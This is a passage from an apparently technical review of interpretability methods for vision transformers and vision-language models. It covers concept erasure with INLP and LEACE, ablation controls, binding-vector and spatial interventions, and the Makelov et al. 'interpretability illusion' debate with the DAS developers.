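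Word accuracy before removal was about 94%, because the model's input included the words in this test. A probe could easily decode where phrases start (always giving the most common answer scores 59%), yet removing this information did not lower accuracy. The restored scores are less informative than they look, because some exceed the original accuracy, so the labels and the retraining evidently do more than repair the damage.

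Removing 585 of 768 directions is imprecise. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer, 2025) repeated the experiment and found that INLP did less damage than random removal for two of the three properties tested. The paper also tested mean projection, which removes one direction per class, running from the average of all other classes to that class's average. For the detailed part of speech, removing 45 directions this way lowered word accuracy to 65.4%, compared with 93.9% after removing 45 random directions. The property still matters, but much of INLP's damage came from the method. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) had similarly found that when INLP removes gender from word vectors, its later steps have about the same effect as random projections.

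LEACE (least-squares concept erasure) finds the smallest edit that defeats every linear probe. *LEACE* (2023) proves that no linear probe can beat a constant guess if and only if all classes have the same average vector. The edit therefore only needs to make the averages equal. For two classes, its formula reduces to

$$h' = h - \big(w \cdot (h-\mu)\big)\,a, \qquad w \cdot a = 1,$$

where $\mu$ is the overall average, $w$ holds the weights of the best least-squares probe and $a$ points from one class average to the other. LEACE measures the property along the probe's weights but subtracts it along the difference of averages.

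The earlier example from brain imaging had class averages of (−1.5, 0) and (1.5, 0) and probe weights of (1, 2). With $a$ = (1, 0), LEACE moves both averages to (0, 0) in one step. The first step of INLP removes the component along (1, 2), which leaves the averages at (−1.2, 0.6) and (1.2, −0.6). If the noise is normally distributed, a new probe is still right about 90% of the time. A second step would remove the property, along with everything else in this two-number token.

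The choice of erasure method can change where a network seems to use a property and how much it seems to depend on it. In a single-layer test on BERT, INLP removed 360 dimensions and LEACE removed 17. The damage was greatest at layer 6 with INLP and at layer 11 with LEACE. *LEACE* also erased parts of speech at every layer of the language model LLaMA 7B, fitting each layer's edit after applying the earlier ones. The model's prediction error rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte, while random erasure left it at 0.69. An older method that also stops linear probes from detecting parts of speech raised the error to 3.24, so relying on it would have overstated their importance.

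None of these methods removes information that only a nonlinear probe can read. In the earlier tomato example, the tokens were (1, 1) or (−1, −1) for red tomatoes and (1, −1) or (−1, 1) for green ones. Both colours have an average of (0, 0), so LEACE would leave the tokens unchanged, and a quadratic probe could still read the colour. Even a linear probe could read it among only the photographs taken in warm light. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) therefore distinguishes erasure over a whole dataset from erasure within each class of the task.

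### Deleting features that accompany the target

A probe may use any feature that helps it predict the label, and a projection guided by the probe then removes that feature too. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) prove in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* that this can happen even when the property's own features allow perfect prediction. The classifiers they analyse choose the boundary with the widest margin between classes, and using a correlated feature widens that margin if the feature separates the hardest examples.

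Suppose most red objects in the training images are circles and most blue ones are squares, and each token has a colour score and a shape score, so that a red circle is (3, −4) and a red square is (3, 4). A probe with the direction (0.96, −0.28), which is tilted away from the colour axis, gives the red circle 4, the red square 1.76, the blue square −4 and the blue circle −1.76, so it classifies every colour correctly. But projecting out this direction turns the red circle into (−0.84, −2.88), which is slightly blue and less clearly a circle. The red square becomes (1.31, 4.49) and is still red. The edit has damaged shape without removing colour, and a layer that uses only shape could now make mistakes.

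Kumar and colleagues tested this with classifiers trained not to use the property in question. For example, they trained a classifier to detect contradictions between sentences using only data in which the presence of negation words did not vary. Removing information about negation should not have affected its accuracy, but INLP reduced it to chance whenever negation and contradiction were correlated in the data used for the removal. A researcher using amnesic probing would have wrongly concluded that the classifier relied on negation.

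LEACE doesn't solve this problem. If red objects are usually circles, the average red token differs from the average blue token in shape as well as colour, and LEACE removes both differences. Lepori and colleagues avoid the problem by combining every shape with every colour in their images. Researchers using photographs would have to balance the correlated properties themselves.

### Scrambling the same-object signal

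The same-object signal is a relation between tokens, so erasing a label from individual tokens can't directly target it. Li and colleagues instead used their quadratic probe to extract a "binding vector" from each patch token at layer 18 of DINOv2-Large, then shuffled these vectors among the patches of each image.

They also tried to strengthen the signal by moving each binding vector towards the average for its object, using the true outlines:

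$$\tilde b_i = (1-\alpha)\,\bar b_{\text{object}} + \alpha\, b_i.$$

At $\alpha = 1$ nothing changes, and at $\alpha = 0$ every patch of an object has the same binding vector. To measure the effects, they trained two new linear heads on the edited representations, one to predict each patch's object class (semantic segmentation) and one to predict which individual object the patch belonged to (instance segmentation). They also measured the DINO loss, using the pretrained model as both student and teacher.

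| Edit | Semantic segmentation accuracy | Instance segmentation accuracy | DINO loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44.14% | 35.14% | 0.6182 |
| Shuffle half of the binding vectors | 41.03% | 31.39% | 0.6591 |
| Shuffle all of them | 39.20% | 28.19% | 0.6749 |
| Move them halfway to the object's average | 44.91% | 36.37% | – |
| Replace them with the object's average | 43.59% | 37.02% | – |

The loss has no value for the last two edits because training crops divide the objects into different patches.

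More shuffling does more damage, as expected if the binding vectors matter. But Li and colleagues don't report shuffling a random subspace of the same size for comparison. Segmentation labels each patch, so moving almost any informative part of a token to the wrong place could lower accuracy. The binding vectors may also contain class information. Semantic segmentation gives two chairs the same label, so a signal that only marks which patches belong to the same object could help only indirectly, yet shuffling lowered the score by 4.9 points.

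Because the segmentation heads are retrained, they can adapt to unusual tokens, so the lower accuracy doesn't merely reflect an old head's errors on unfamiliar input. However, a new head's accuracy measures what can still be decoded after the edit, much as a probe's does, and not how an existing segmentation system used the signal. The DINO loss is closer to the network's own task because it requires no retraining, but for the same reason any unfamiliar disturbance may raise it.

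The gain from injecting the object averages is also ambiguous. Averaging within the true outlines adds information about which patches belong together, so the improvement shows that the later layers and the new head can use this information, but not that DINOv2 normally supplies it. Averaging a random subspace over each object's true outline might also help, since it would give the object's patches the same values in that subspace.

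Li and colleagues acknowledge that the rise in the DINO loss "falls short of demonstrating a causal link to downstream task performance". Scrambling the probe's directions makes the representation less useful for segmentation and raises the DINO loss, but the experiment doesn't show how much of either effect comes from grouping.

### Editing the directions of a depth probe

Random subspaces do appear as a control in work on depth. Zhou, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Geometric Representations in Self-Supervised Vision Transformers via Subspace Intervention*, trained linear probes to predict the distance to each part of an indoor scene. They then used singular value decomposition, which splits a matrix into separate directions and ranks them by strength, on the probe's weights:

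$$W = U\Sigma V^\top.$$

The first $k$ columns of $V$, written $V_k$, are the input directions that affect the probe most. Zhou and colleagues either kept only those directions, $V_kV_k^\top h$, or removed them, $h - V_kV_k^\top h$, and passed the result to the same probe without retraining it.

The main experiment concatenated tokens from four layers of a Large model, giving 4,096 numbers per patch. The full probe predicted depth to within a factor of 1.25 for 91.6% of the scene with DINOv2 and 60.3% with MAE. With MAE, 32 directions recovered over 98% of the full probe's score, while DINOv2's score leveled off only with at least 64. Random directions scored below 18%, as did what remained after removing the top directions.

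The probe's performance collapses after removal partly because the probe uses only the directions in its weights. Removing the strongest of these from a token leaves the probe with little usable information, even if the token still contains depth information that a new probe could find. The edited tokens also never pass through later layers of DINOv2 or MAE. The experiment therefore shows that a depth probe needs few directions, but not that either network uses them.

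Researchers could apply this method to objects by decomposing the same-object probe's matrix, shuffling only its strongest directions, and comparing the damage with that from shuffling random and leftover directions. They could also check whether retraining the probe from different random starting points produces the same directions. When Zhou and colleagues did this with the DINOv2 depth probe, the top 16 directions were very similar each time, but those beyond about the 64th were not. The number of directions for depth is weak evidence of how many the same-object signal uses, because depth is a property of one patch and the same-object signal is a relation between two.

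Same-object and geometric information may still overlap, since depth often changes abruptly at an object's edge. In DINOv2, probes for surface orientation were most accurate at layer 18, the layer that Li and colleagues edited. If the same-object subspace shares directions with the geometry subspaces, shuffling it would also disrupt the geometric information.

### When removal does no damage

If removing a signal leaves performance intact, that is weak evidence that the network doesn't use the information. The network may have used it in an earlier layer, as Elazar and colleagues suggest for phrase boundaries in BERT, or may hold a copy elsewhere. Both explanations also apply when additive edits fail in later layers. The information may also remain in a nonlinear form that the edit didn't remove.

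Kousar and Zia found strong signs of redundancy in MambaVision, a family of image classifiers that combine attention with another way of moving information between patches. In the smallest model, replacing one attention block's output with its average lowered accuracy by a mean of 0.49 percentage points. Replacing the outputs of all six blocks together lowered it by 20.6 points, about seven times the sum of the separate effects, so testing the blocks only one at a time would have made attention seem almost unnecessary.

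Later layers can also compensate for a removal. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) found that ablating one attention layer of a language model caused another to compensate. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) found such compensation in several model families. It was usually incomplete and varied greatly between prompts, sometimes exceeding the effect that was removed.

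Ahmad and colleagues argue that compensation can happen without a backup that switches on after the damage. Suppose a signal adds 10 to the score for the correct answer, a later component subtracts 60% of the signal's contribution and other evidence adds 5. The total is 10 − 6 + 5 = 9. Removing the signal also removes the subtraction, which leaves 5, so the score falls by only 4 even though the later component still follows the same rule. In four language models that judged whether statements were true, Ahmad and colleagues varied the strength of the main signal and measured 81 later components. The contributions of 68 changed roughly in proportion to the signal, and 52 of those opposed it.

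These experiments on compensation all concern language models, so how often it hides the use of object information in vision transformers remains open.

### When any disturbance does damage

The opposite error is to attribute damage to the missing information when the network is only sensitive to edits at that point. To separate these two causes, Kousar and Zia compared each mean ablation with a disturbance of the same norm. They took the change that the ablation made to a block's output, shuffled its entries, and added the shuffled change to the original output instead.

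In DeiT-Small, a vision transformer trained to classify ImageNet images, ablating the first attention layer reduced accuracy by 1.4 points, while the shuffled disturbance reduced it by 10.1. The real ablation did significantly more damage than the shuffled disturbance in five of the twelve layers, by up to 4.2 points, and significantly less in two. In the smallest MambaVision model, the real and shuffled disturbances did nearly the same damage in almost every block. Without the comparison, a researcher might have taken the size of each drop as a measure of how important the block's computation was.

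A random subspace with the same number of dimensions is a limited control because tokens usually vary more along a probe's directions than along random ones, so projecting out random directions changes the tokens less. Matching the length of the change corrects this, but shuffling the entries can put large values where the network normally has small ones, which may explain the severe damage in DeiT-Small's first layer. Kousar and Zia therefore also tried flipping the signs of randomly chosen entries, which leaves each entry's size unchanged. If the real removal does more damage than all of these controls, there is much better evidence that the removed content matters.

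### Controls for each problem

| Problem | Control |
|---|---|
| Any edit of this size would do damage | Edit random subspaces, matching both the number of dimensions and the length of the change |
| The edit removes correlated features | Balance the images, and repeat the edit on a network trained so that it cannot use the property |
| The information survives the edit | Train new linear and nonlinear probes on the edited tokens, on other tokens and at later layers |
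| Copies or later layers make up for the loss | Remove the information from several layers and groups of tokens together, with equally large random edits for comparison |
| The network used the information earlier | Repeat the removal at every earlier layer |
| A retrained head adapts to the edit | Report results for both the original head and a retrained one |
| Something else in the subspace causes the damage | Restore only the target information and check whether performance recovers |

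For the same-object signal, the last control could use an arbitrary code. After shuffling the binding vectors, a researcher would choose a different random vector from the same subspace for each object and give it to all of that object's patches. These vectors would mark which patches belong together without indicating the object's class or position. The researcher would measure recovery with a head trained on unedited tokens, since a new head could learn the codes. Recovery would be good evidence that the later layers can use grouping itself. Failure would be harder to interpret, because those layers may respond only to the codes that DINOv2 normally produces.

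## Testing whether a language model uses what the image encoder represents

Lepori and colleagues had to fine-tune every vision transformer before it could judge sameness. A vision-language model doesn't need this step because it connects a vision transformer, called the image encoder, to a language model that answers questions about the image. A researcher can ask "What colour is the square on the left?", edit the encoder's tokens and see whether the answer changes.

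### From patch tokens to an answer

In the common LLaVA design, a small network called an adapter converts each patch token into a vector the same size as the language model's word vectors. These vectors, called image tokens, come before the question in the prompt. The language model's attention moves information from them to the words that follow, and the state at the last word determines the answer. Each word or image token receives information only from what precedes it, so the question does not affect the image tokens.

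Other models connect the image encoder to the language model differently. LLaMA-3.2 keeps the image tokens out of the prompt and lets certain layers of the language model attend to them. Qwen2-VL merges each block of four patches into one token, and Qwen3-VL also sends features from the middle of the encoder to the language model's first layers.

*Lost in the Slots* (Dey, Sahdev et al., 2026) uses the usual LLaVA training, which first trains the adapter alone and then trains the adapter and the language model together. The encoder stays frozen, so its original training determines what its tokens encode about an image. A wrong answer may come from the encoder, the adapter or the language model.

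### Editing the subject of a photograph

In *Line of Sight*, Rajaram, Schwettmann and colleagues (2025) tested whether LLaVA-NeXT, which has a CLIP encoder, uses the class of the main object in a photograph. At each layer of the language model, they averaged the image tokens and trained a linear probe to predict which of the 1,000 ImageNet classes the photograph belonged to. The probes were about as accurate as probes trained directly on encoders such as DINO.

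The intervention added the difference between the average states for two classes to every image token. When it shifted the representation of a photograph of hay bales towards "pizza", the model described a picnic, changing the subject but keeping the outdoor setting. A second language model graded how far the answers had moved towards the new class and how coherent they were, and its grades agreed well with people's judgments. The intervention worked best in the early layers.

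Directions derived from the words for the two classes did no better than random ones. The language model therefore seems to represent a pizza in an image differently from the word "pizza", at least in the layers where the edits work.

Rajaram and colleagues also zeroed all the image tokens at one layer at a time. Doing this in early layers ruined the descriptions, but doing it after layer 12 had a negligible effect on their coherence. They conclude that the information has moved to the text tokens by then. However, a fluent description of the wrong object would also score well for coherence, so the weaker effect of class edits in later layers is better evidence for this conclusion.

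### Replacing the tokens of individual objects

*Signals Are Present, Predictions Fail* (Yoshida, Kudo and colleagues, 2026) studies single objects using diagrams of five lettered nodes joined by arrows, with questions such as "What shape is node A?". The main model was Qwen3-VL-8B. The researchers trained linear probes on the patch or image tokens at each layer to predict the answer.

Early versions of these probes reached 100% accuracy in some places by outputting the colour of whatever node the patch covered, whether or not it was node A. Yoshida and colleagues fixed this by adding training diagrams without a node A, for which the correct output was "not present".

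At every position where a probe beat chance, they then replaced the state with the average state over all images and positions. As a control, they did the same at an equal number of random positions. The last four columns show how many more points of accuracy the model lost or gained when they replaced the states at the probe-selected positions than when they replaced those at the random ones.

| Question | Chance | Accuracy without edits | Encoder, layer 27 | Language model, layer 0 | Layer 18 | Layer 35 |
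|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shape of a node | 20.0% | 78.4% | −55.7 | −52.0 | −10.4 | 0.0 |
| Colour of an arrow | 12.5% | 80.6% | −32.9 | −28.8 | −30.7 | 0.0 |
| Number of arrows into a node | 20.0% | 53.7% | −17.5 | −19.7 | −3.9 | 0.0 |
| Direction of an arrow | 50.0% | 53.9% | −0.6 | −0.5 | +1.8 | −0.2 |

The positions selected for a node's properties cluster around that node, while many random positions fall on white background. Replacing a token also removes everything else in it, including the letter that identifies the node. The experiment shows that the model needs the tokens around node A to answer questions about node A, but not that it uses the information the probe read. An interchange that changed only the node's shape would test whether the model uses that information.

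Tartaglini, Grant and colleagues came closer to this in *Diagnosing Bottlenecks in Data Visualization Understanding by Vision-Language Models* (2025). They tested LLaMA-3.2, LLaVA-OneVision and InternVL3 on 3,968 questions about scatter plots with 1 to 16 dots, such as where a dot is or how far apart two dots are. They ran a model on two plots with the same question and copied the encoder's tokens for the dots from one run to the other.

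At the encoder's first layer, this swap always produced the answer for the source plot, as expected, because swapping tokens before any attention amounts to exchanging the images. In deeper layers, swapping the dot tokens had less effect, while the effect of swapping all the other tokens held steady or grew. Swapping the whole layer worked better than swapping either group alone. The encoder evidently spreads information about the dots across the image tokens, and the model uses both groups.

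Kumar S, Bhatt and Singh (2026) likewise found in *Where To Look?* that the image tokens that most influence an answer often lie outside the object in question, so editing only the object's own tokens would miss them.

### Left and right

*The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision-Language Models* tested spatial relations using images of three objects in a row or column, with questions such as which colour is to the left of the green square. Probes decoded the order of the objects from background tokens as well as from the objects' own tokens, which was a reason to try interchange interventions both with and without the background tokens.

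Suppose the base image shows red, green and blue squares from left to right, and the source image shows them in reverse. The researchers copy the source's red square from the right to the left of the base image, and its blue square from the left to the right. The colours in the base stay where they were, but each copied square now has the encoder's code for the opposite side. In Qwen2-VL-7B, copying only the squares did not reliably change the answer. Copying the whole strip of tokens around each square changed the answer from red to blue at every point from the language model's input up to layer 24.

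To test whether the language model can work out the order by itself, the researchers replaced each square's tokens with those from an image containing only a square of the same colour, placed in the middle. They replaced the background tokens with those from an empty image. Accuracy fell from 100% to 60%, still above the 33% expected by chance. Swapping only the squares' tokens now changed the answer, in layers 11 to 20. The language model had apparently rebuilt the order, perhaps from the sequence of tokens in the prompt, and stored it in the objects' tokens.

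The researchers conclude that the encoder is the main source of spatial order and the language model is a backup. The 40-point drop may exaggerate the difference, because the edit makes the encoder's tokens represent all three squares as being in the middle. A model might perform better with no position information than with misleading information.

Pixtral-12B is an exception. Strip swaps worked only in layers 8 to 17 of its language model, and removing the encoder's order information raised its accuracy on one set of images from 55% to 78%. Its language model therefore seems to compute the order with little help from the encoder.

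For photographs, the researchers added the probes' directions to every image token. When they picked the best strength for each photograph, this corrected 54.5% of Qwen2-VL-2B's spatial errors, against 13.1% for random directions. With a strength chosen on other photographs, it corrected 32% of left-right errors and 38% of above-below errors, against 16% and 19% for random directions, but these figures come from only 31 and 21 errors. It is also unclear why the edit helps, because the formula as written adds the same vector to every token, which leaves the difference between left-hand and right-hand tokens unchanged.

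Kang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Mechanisms for Spatiotemporal Reasoning in Vision Language Models*, find that the decisive information is in the words of the question. They ran models on a photograph and its mirror image, then swapped part of the state at one layer between the two runs. Swapping the image tokens had a strong effect in early layers, but this effect faded in later layers as the effect of swapping the text tokens grew. Swapping the words that name the objects had an effect only in a narrow band of middle layers.

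From those words, they extracted a vector for each cell of a 4 × 4 grid:

$$\Delta(i,j) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{o}\big[\phi(o;i,j) - \bar\phi(o)\big].$$

Here $\phi(o;i,j)$ is the state at the word for object $o$ when the object is in cell $(i,j)$, $\bar\phi(o)$ is its average over all cells, and $N$ is the number of objects. Subtracting the average removes what is specific to the object and leaves its location. Across 11 models, replacing one location vector with another reversed the model's preference between the correct answer and its opposite in a median of about 64% of cases. Noise of the same length did so in 29.5%, so edits of this size disrupted the models considerably regardless of direction.

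The two accounts conflict less than they seem to. Kang and colleagues derive their vectors from attention that copies position from an object's patches to its name, so the words may hold information that the encoder supplied earlier. The mirror swaps are consistent with this order. The remaining dispute is over how much the language model computes itself, and the Pixtral results suggest that this varies between models.

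### Binding vectors

Location can also mark which things belong together. Feng and Steinhardt proposed that text-only language models mark these pairings with binding vectors, which act as matching tags. If a text mentions two people and their cities, the states for the first person and city share one tag, and the states for the second person and city share another, regardless of the names. Saravanan, Tapaswi and Gandhi tested this idea in LLaVA-OneVision in *Investigating Mechanisms for In-Context Vision Language Binding*, using images such as one of a green sphere and a red cube. The text stated that the green object contained item P and the red object contained item I, and the model had to identify which item the sphere contained.

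They assume that each state is a sum of content and tag:

$$Z_{O_k} = f_O(O_k) + b_O(k).$$

$O_k$ is the object in pair $k$, $f_O$ encodes what the object is, and $b_O$ is a tag that encodes which pair it belongs to. If the same green sphere appears in pair 0 in one example and pair 1 in another, subtracting one of its states from the other cancels the content and leaves the difference between the tags. Saravanan and colleagues averaged this difference over many examples, then added it to one object and subtracted it from the other to swap their tags. They did the same for the items and the colour words.

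| Tags exchanged | Original item chosen, pair 0 | Original item chosen, pair 1 | Same edit with random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | – |
| Objects | 0% | 5% | 100% |
| Items | 5% | 0% | 100% |
| Colour words | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Objects and items | 100% | 95% | 100% |

Exchanging the objects' tags makes the model pair the sphere with the cube's item. Exchanging the items' tags as well makes the tags match again and restores the original answer. This is much stronger evidence than a single successful swap, since a second edit would not repair general damage to the network. The colour words have no effect, probably because the model has already used them to tag the items.

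The tags on the objects probably encode their positions. Image tokens come before the text in this kind of model, so they cannot encode which item the text will assign to each object, and the objects always stood in the same two places. The edit worked best when it extended three tokens beyond the object on every side, which again suggests that the information spreads into the background.

Assouel, Campbell and Webb (2025), in *Visual symbolic mechanisms*, found direct evidence for tags based on position in Qwen2-VL-7B. To name the colour of a particular shape, the model appears first to work out where the shape is and then to look up the colour at that place. Assouel and colleagues took four objects in a 2 × 2 grid and measured the average difference between the attention keys of two positions, $D_{A\to B}$. They then exchanged the position codes:

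$$K_A' = K_A + D_{A\to B}, \qquad K_B' = K_B - D_{A\to B}.$$

After the edit, a query for position A matches the object at B. When the edit was made in layers 21 to 28, the model gave the other object's colour 93% to 99% of the time, although the edit had not moved any colour. The same edit was much less effective before layer 21.

*The Dual Mechanisms* found the same two steps by copying the state at the last word from a source run, which had different colours and a different question, into a base run. At layers 20 to 22, the model answered with the colour that the base image had at the source's position. From layer 23, it answered with the source's colour. All five models tested showed both phases, though at different layers. *How VLMs Plan What's Next* (2026) identified attention heads that connect a shape named in the question to the image. Patching the same heads redirected other kinds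 of request in 81% to 99% of cases, compared with at most 4% for random heads.

Assouel and colleagues also tried to repair binding errors, which are more common when objects share colours and shapes. With 16 such objects, the model described the missing one correctly 59% of the time, compared with 79% on easier images, where the objects were more distinct. Replacing the model's state at the last word with its average over easier images with the same target position raised accuracy to 70%. They conclude that weak position codes cause many of the errors. But the edit supplies the correct position, which might help on any difficult image. Applying it to the 21% of easier images that the model got wrong would show whether the benefit is specific to objects with shared features.

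### How long the model needs the image tokens

In LLaVA-NeXT, the image tokens seem to matter little after layer 12, but in Qwen2-VL-7B, edits to the image tokens' keys work best in the last eight of its 28 layers. Halfway through its language model, Qwen3-VL still needs the image tokens to identify an arrow's colour, but it doesn't need them at layer 35.

The questions may explain the difference. Rajaram and colleagues asked about the photograph's main subject, which the model can pass to the text early. To report the colour of one object among several, the model must first determine which image position to use, so it must return to the image later. The models and measures also differ, so a fair comparison would ask the same model both kinds of question and score whether the answers are correct.

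### Correct information and wrong answers

Tartaglini and colleagues report a clear case in which a model's answers do not reflect information present in its image encoder. They trained a separate linear probe for each of the 16 possible dots, such as "red square", and tested it on coordinates excluded from its training. The probes were 100% accurate in all three encoders, even though LLaMA-3.2 and LLaVA-OneVision listed only about 20% of the coordinates correctly in the most crowded plots. Probe accuracy was lower in the language models, and in LLaVA-OneVision it dropped sharply and did not recover.

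Tartaglini and colleagues attribute the errors to the transfer of information from the encoder to the language model. Giving the two vision-language models the correct coordinates as text greatly improved their answers, which shows that they can do much of the later arithmetic. Because the text bypasses both the encoder and the transfer, this result can't show which of them causes the errors. The evidence on that point comes from the probes, but each probe had learned in advance where to find one particular dot. The language model has a harder task because it must find the dot from the words "red square".

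Giving the models correct coordinates also made their answers worse on questions about a pattern across many dots, such as a correlation. The models evidently do not solve those problems by reading off each dot. Fine-tuning on 100,000 examples raised accuracy from 54–67% to 78–86%, so a good part of the difficulty came from too little training on the task.

The evidence that the image encoder represents arrow direction at all is weak. Yoshida and colleagues count a probe as successful if it beats chance, and they report the best position in each layer. On 200 test images, a probe that guessed between two directions would typically score 3.5 points above or below 50%, so the best of several hundred positions could reach 60% by luck. In their appendix, they describe arrow direction as "poorly captured" by linear probes. The intervention can't show whether the information is present, because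 the model was already answering close to chance.

Zhang (2026), in *Encoded but Disconnected*, tested models on yes-or-no questions about whether an object is in an image. When a model answered wrongly, applying the language model's final output step to its middle layers gave the correct answer in 68% to 91% of cases, depending on the model. Yet copying middle-layer states from other runs almost never corrected the output, so Zhang infers that the model does not use the encoded answer.

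Both halves of this argument are open to doubt. When a model wrongly answered "no", the middle layers gave "yes" at least 95% of the time, but when it wrongly answered "yes", they gave "no" in fewer than 5% of cases, so the middle layers may be biased toward "yes" regardless of the image. The patching test also used source images whose correct answer differed from that of the base image. If the base image contains a remote control and the model wrongly answers "no", the source must be an image for which "no" is correct, so copying its state can only support the mistake.

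In *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness*, Nooralahzadeh, Rohanian and colleagues (2026) studied cases where an image conflicts with general knowledge, such as a blue banana that the model calls yellow. Linear probes could read the visual attribute from early layers with an AUC above 0.86, and almost all the causal effect in their patching experiments came from the image tokens. Edits to the early layers improved answers by at most 3.8% and made them worse in some settings. The model has information about the colour available, but strengthening that information does not correct most of the errors.

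Dey and colleagues tested whether irrelevant objects interfere with the language model's answers. They blacked out everything in the image except the objects named in the question, then ran the encoder on both the original and the blacked-out image. When they combined object tokens from the original with background tokens from the blacked-out image, Qwen2.5-VL's accuracy on questions about whether an object is present rose from 78.7% to 81.5%. Combining object tokens from the blacked-out image with background tokens from the original gave 79.1%.

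They attribute the distraction to the language model, but the encoder may have contributed by spreading information about other objects into the background. The blackout could also reveal the answer, because an object detector selected what to keep. If it found nothing because the object was absent, the whole image would go black.

### What a wrong answer shows about the encoder

A wrong answer doesn't show that the encoder missed something, and a successful probe doesn't show that the encoder did its part. Counting illustrates both points. *Unveiling the Visual Counting Bottleneck in Vision-Language Models* (2026) uses images of black stones on a board and trains a probe to detect a stone at each encoder token. Adding up the detections gives a "hidden number" $N_H$, which splits the error in two:

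$$\text{vision gap} = |N_H - N_G|, \qquad \text{language gap} = |N_H - N_P|,$$

where $N_G$ is the true number and $N_P$ the model's answer. If there are 60 stones, the probe finds 58 and the model answers 45, the vision gap is 2 and the language gap 13. But the researcher did the adding. The encoder represented the stones without necessarily representing how many there were, and whether that counts as a failure of the language model depends on which of the two one expects to count.

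*All the Facts, Still the Wrong Answer* (2026) reports that probes identified which items belonged to the correct solution better than they predicted whether the model would answer correctly. The paper does not conclude from this that the model had solved the problem internally, because identifying the parts of a solution is easier than assembling them.

Correct answers reveal more about the encoder than wrong ones do, as long as the question can't be answered without the image. A model may call a banana yellow without using the image, but if it calls the banana blue, it almost certainly used the image.

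A more direct test for wrong answers is to replace only the encoder's output, using tokens from a clearer image of the same scene. If the answer becomes correct, the original tokens lacked something this language model needed, or contained something that misled it, even if a probe could read the relevant fact from them. If the answer stays wrong, but the new tokens lead to correct answers to other questions about the same object, the error more likely comes from the language model.

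## When an intervention works through a pathway the model does not normally use

In the tomato example, an edit from red to green produced the predicted answer by activating a mould detector that stays inactive on ordinary photographs. A swap between two real states can also produce the predicted answer through a normally inactive pathway. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, built a network small enough to trace this error by hand, then looked for it in a language model.

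### A network with three hidden units

The network receives a number $x$, computes three hidden units and adds them up with fixed weights:

$$h = (x,\ 0,\ x), \qquad y = 0 \times h_1 + 2 \times h_2 + 1 \times h_3 = x.$$

The first unit varies with the input but has no connection to the output. The second is connected to the output but dormant, meaning it is 0 for every input. The third carries the input to the output.

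If the base input is 1 and the source input is 5, the hidden states are (1, 0, 1) and (5, 0, 5), which differ by (4, 0, 4). Along the direction halfway between the first two units, $v = (1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$, the difference is $4/\sqrt{2}$, so swapping along $v$ adds $(4/\sqrt{2})\,v = (2, 2, 0)$ to the base hidden state.

| What the researcher copies | Hidden units afterwards | Output |
|---|---|---|
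| Nothing | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| The first unit | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| The second unit | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| The third unit | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| The direction halfway between the first and second | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |

The last swap gives the source's output even though the third unit still holds the base's value. This takes both of the first two units, because the first supplies a difference between the two inputs and the second turns that difference into a change in the output. For any base $x$ and source $x'$, the output is $2 \times (x'-x)/2 + x = x'$, so interchange intervention accuracy would be 100%, and testing on new pairs would not reveal the problem.

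Makelov and colleagues concede that the distinction between the units is artificial in such a small network. Rotating the hidden layer, along with the weights on either side, leaves the network's function unchanged. In suitable new coordinates, the halfway direction carries the input to the output, a second direction varies without affecting the output, and a third is always 0. Calling the halfway direction misleading therefore requires a reason to prefer the original units. They argue that the boundaries between attention heads and MLPs provide that reason in a real transformer.

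### An MLP between two groups of attention heads

When a sentence says that Mary and John went to a shop and breaks off after "John gave a bottle of milk to", the language model GPT-2 Small supplies "Mary". Earlier work had found that attention heads in layers 7 and 8 write to the residual stream whether the repeated name came first or second, and that heads in layers 9 to 11 read this signal and copy the other name. The MLP in layer 8 lies between the two groups but seemed to contribute almost nothing.

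Makelov and colleagues used DAS to find one direction in this MLP's 3,072 hidden units and another in the residual stream just after it. They swapped the activation's value along each direction between sentences that mention the two names in opposite orders. This swap should make the model prefer "John". They measured the logit difference, the model's score for "Mary" minus its score for "John". A fall of more than 100% means the preference reverses on average.

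| What they swapped | Fall in logit difference | Answers changed to the other name |
|---|---|---|
| MLP direction | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Its part that the MLP's output weights can read | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| The whole MLP | −8% | 0.0% |
| Residual-stream direction | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Its part that the name-copying heads can read | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| The whole residual-stream state | 123.6% | 54.8% |

The MLP's output weights convert 3,072 numbers into 768, so at least 2,304 of the input dimensions don't affect the output. Removing the part of the MLP direction that lies in those dimensions should make no difference if the direction works as it appears to, but it eliminated most of the effect. Swapping the whole MLP made the model slightly more confident in "Mary". The remaining part of the direction also varied much less with the order of the names than the removed part did, as in the small network.

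The residual-stream direction passed the same checks. Every direction in the stream can affect at least one later component, so Makelov and colleagues removed the part of this direction that does not affect three of the name-copying heads. They also used those heads alone to compute the direction that most shifts their attention between the names. Its cosine similarity with the direction from DAS was 0.78, compared with about 0.03 for random directions.

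They expect such misleading directions in most MLPs between a component that writes a signal and one that reads it. The MLP's hidden units receive the signal from the residual stream, and its output weights can write in almost any direction, so a search can combine a direction that carries the signal with one that affects the later component. When they replaced the MLP's weights with random ones, they found a direction with an even stronger effect on the model's answer.

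### The reply from the developers of DAS

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion". They argue that a network's states generally vary in some directions that later layers ignore, so a genuine representation can include such directions too. Requiring later layers to use every part of a representation would, they argue, rule out good explanations.

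One example is the third unit of the small network, which everyone agrees the network uses to produce its output. Removing the part of this unit's direction that doesn't affect the output leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2). A swap along this vector gives 1.8 instead of 5, so the check appears to reject a unit that the network does use.

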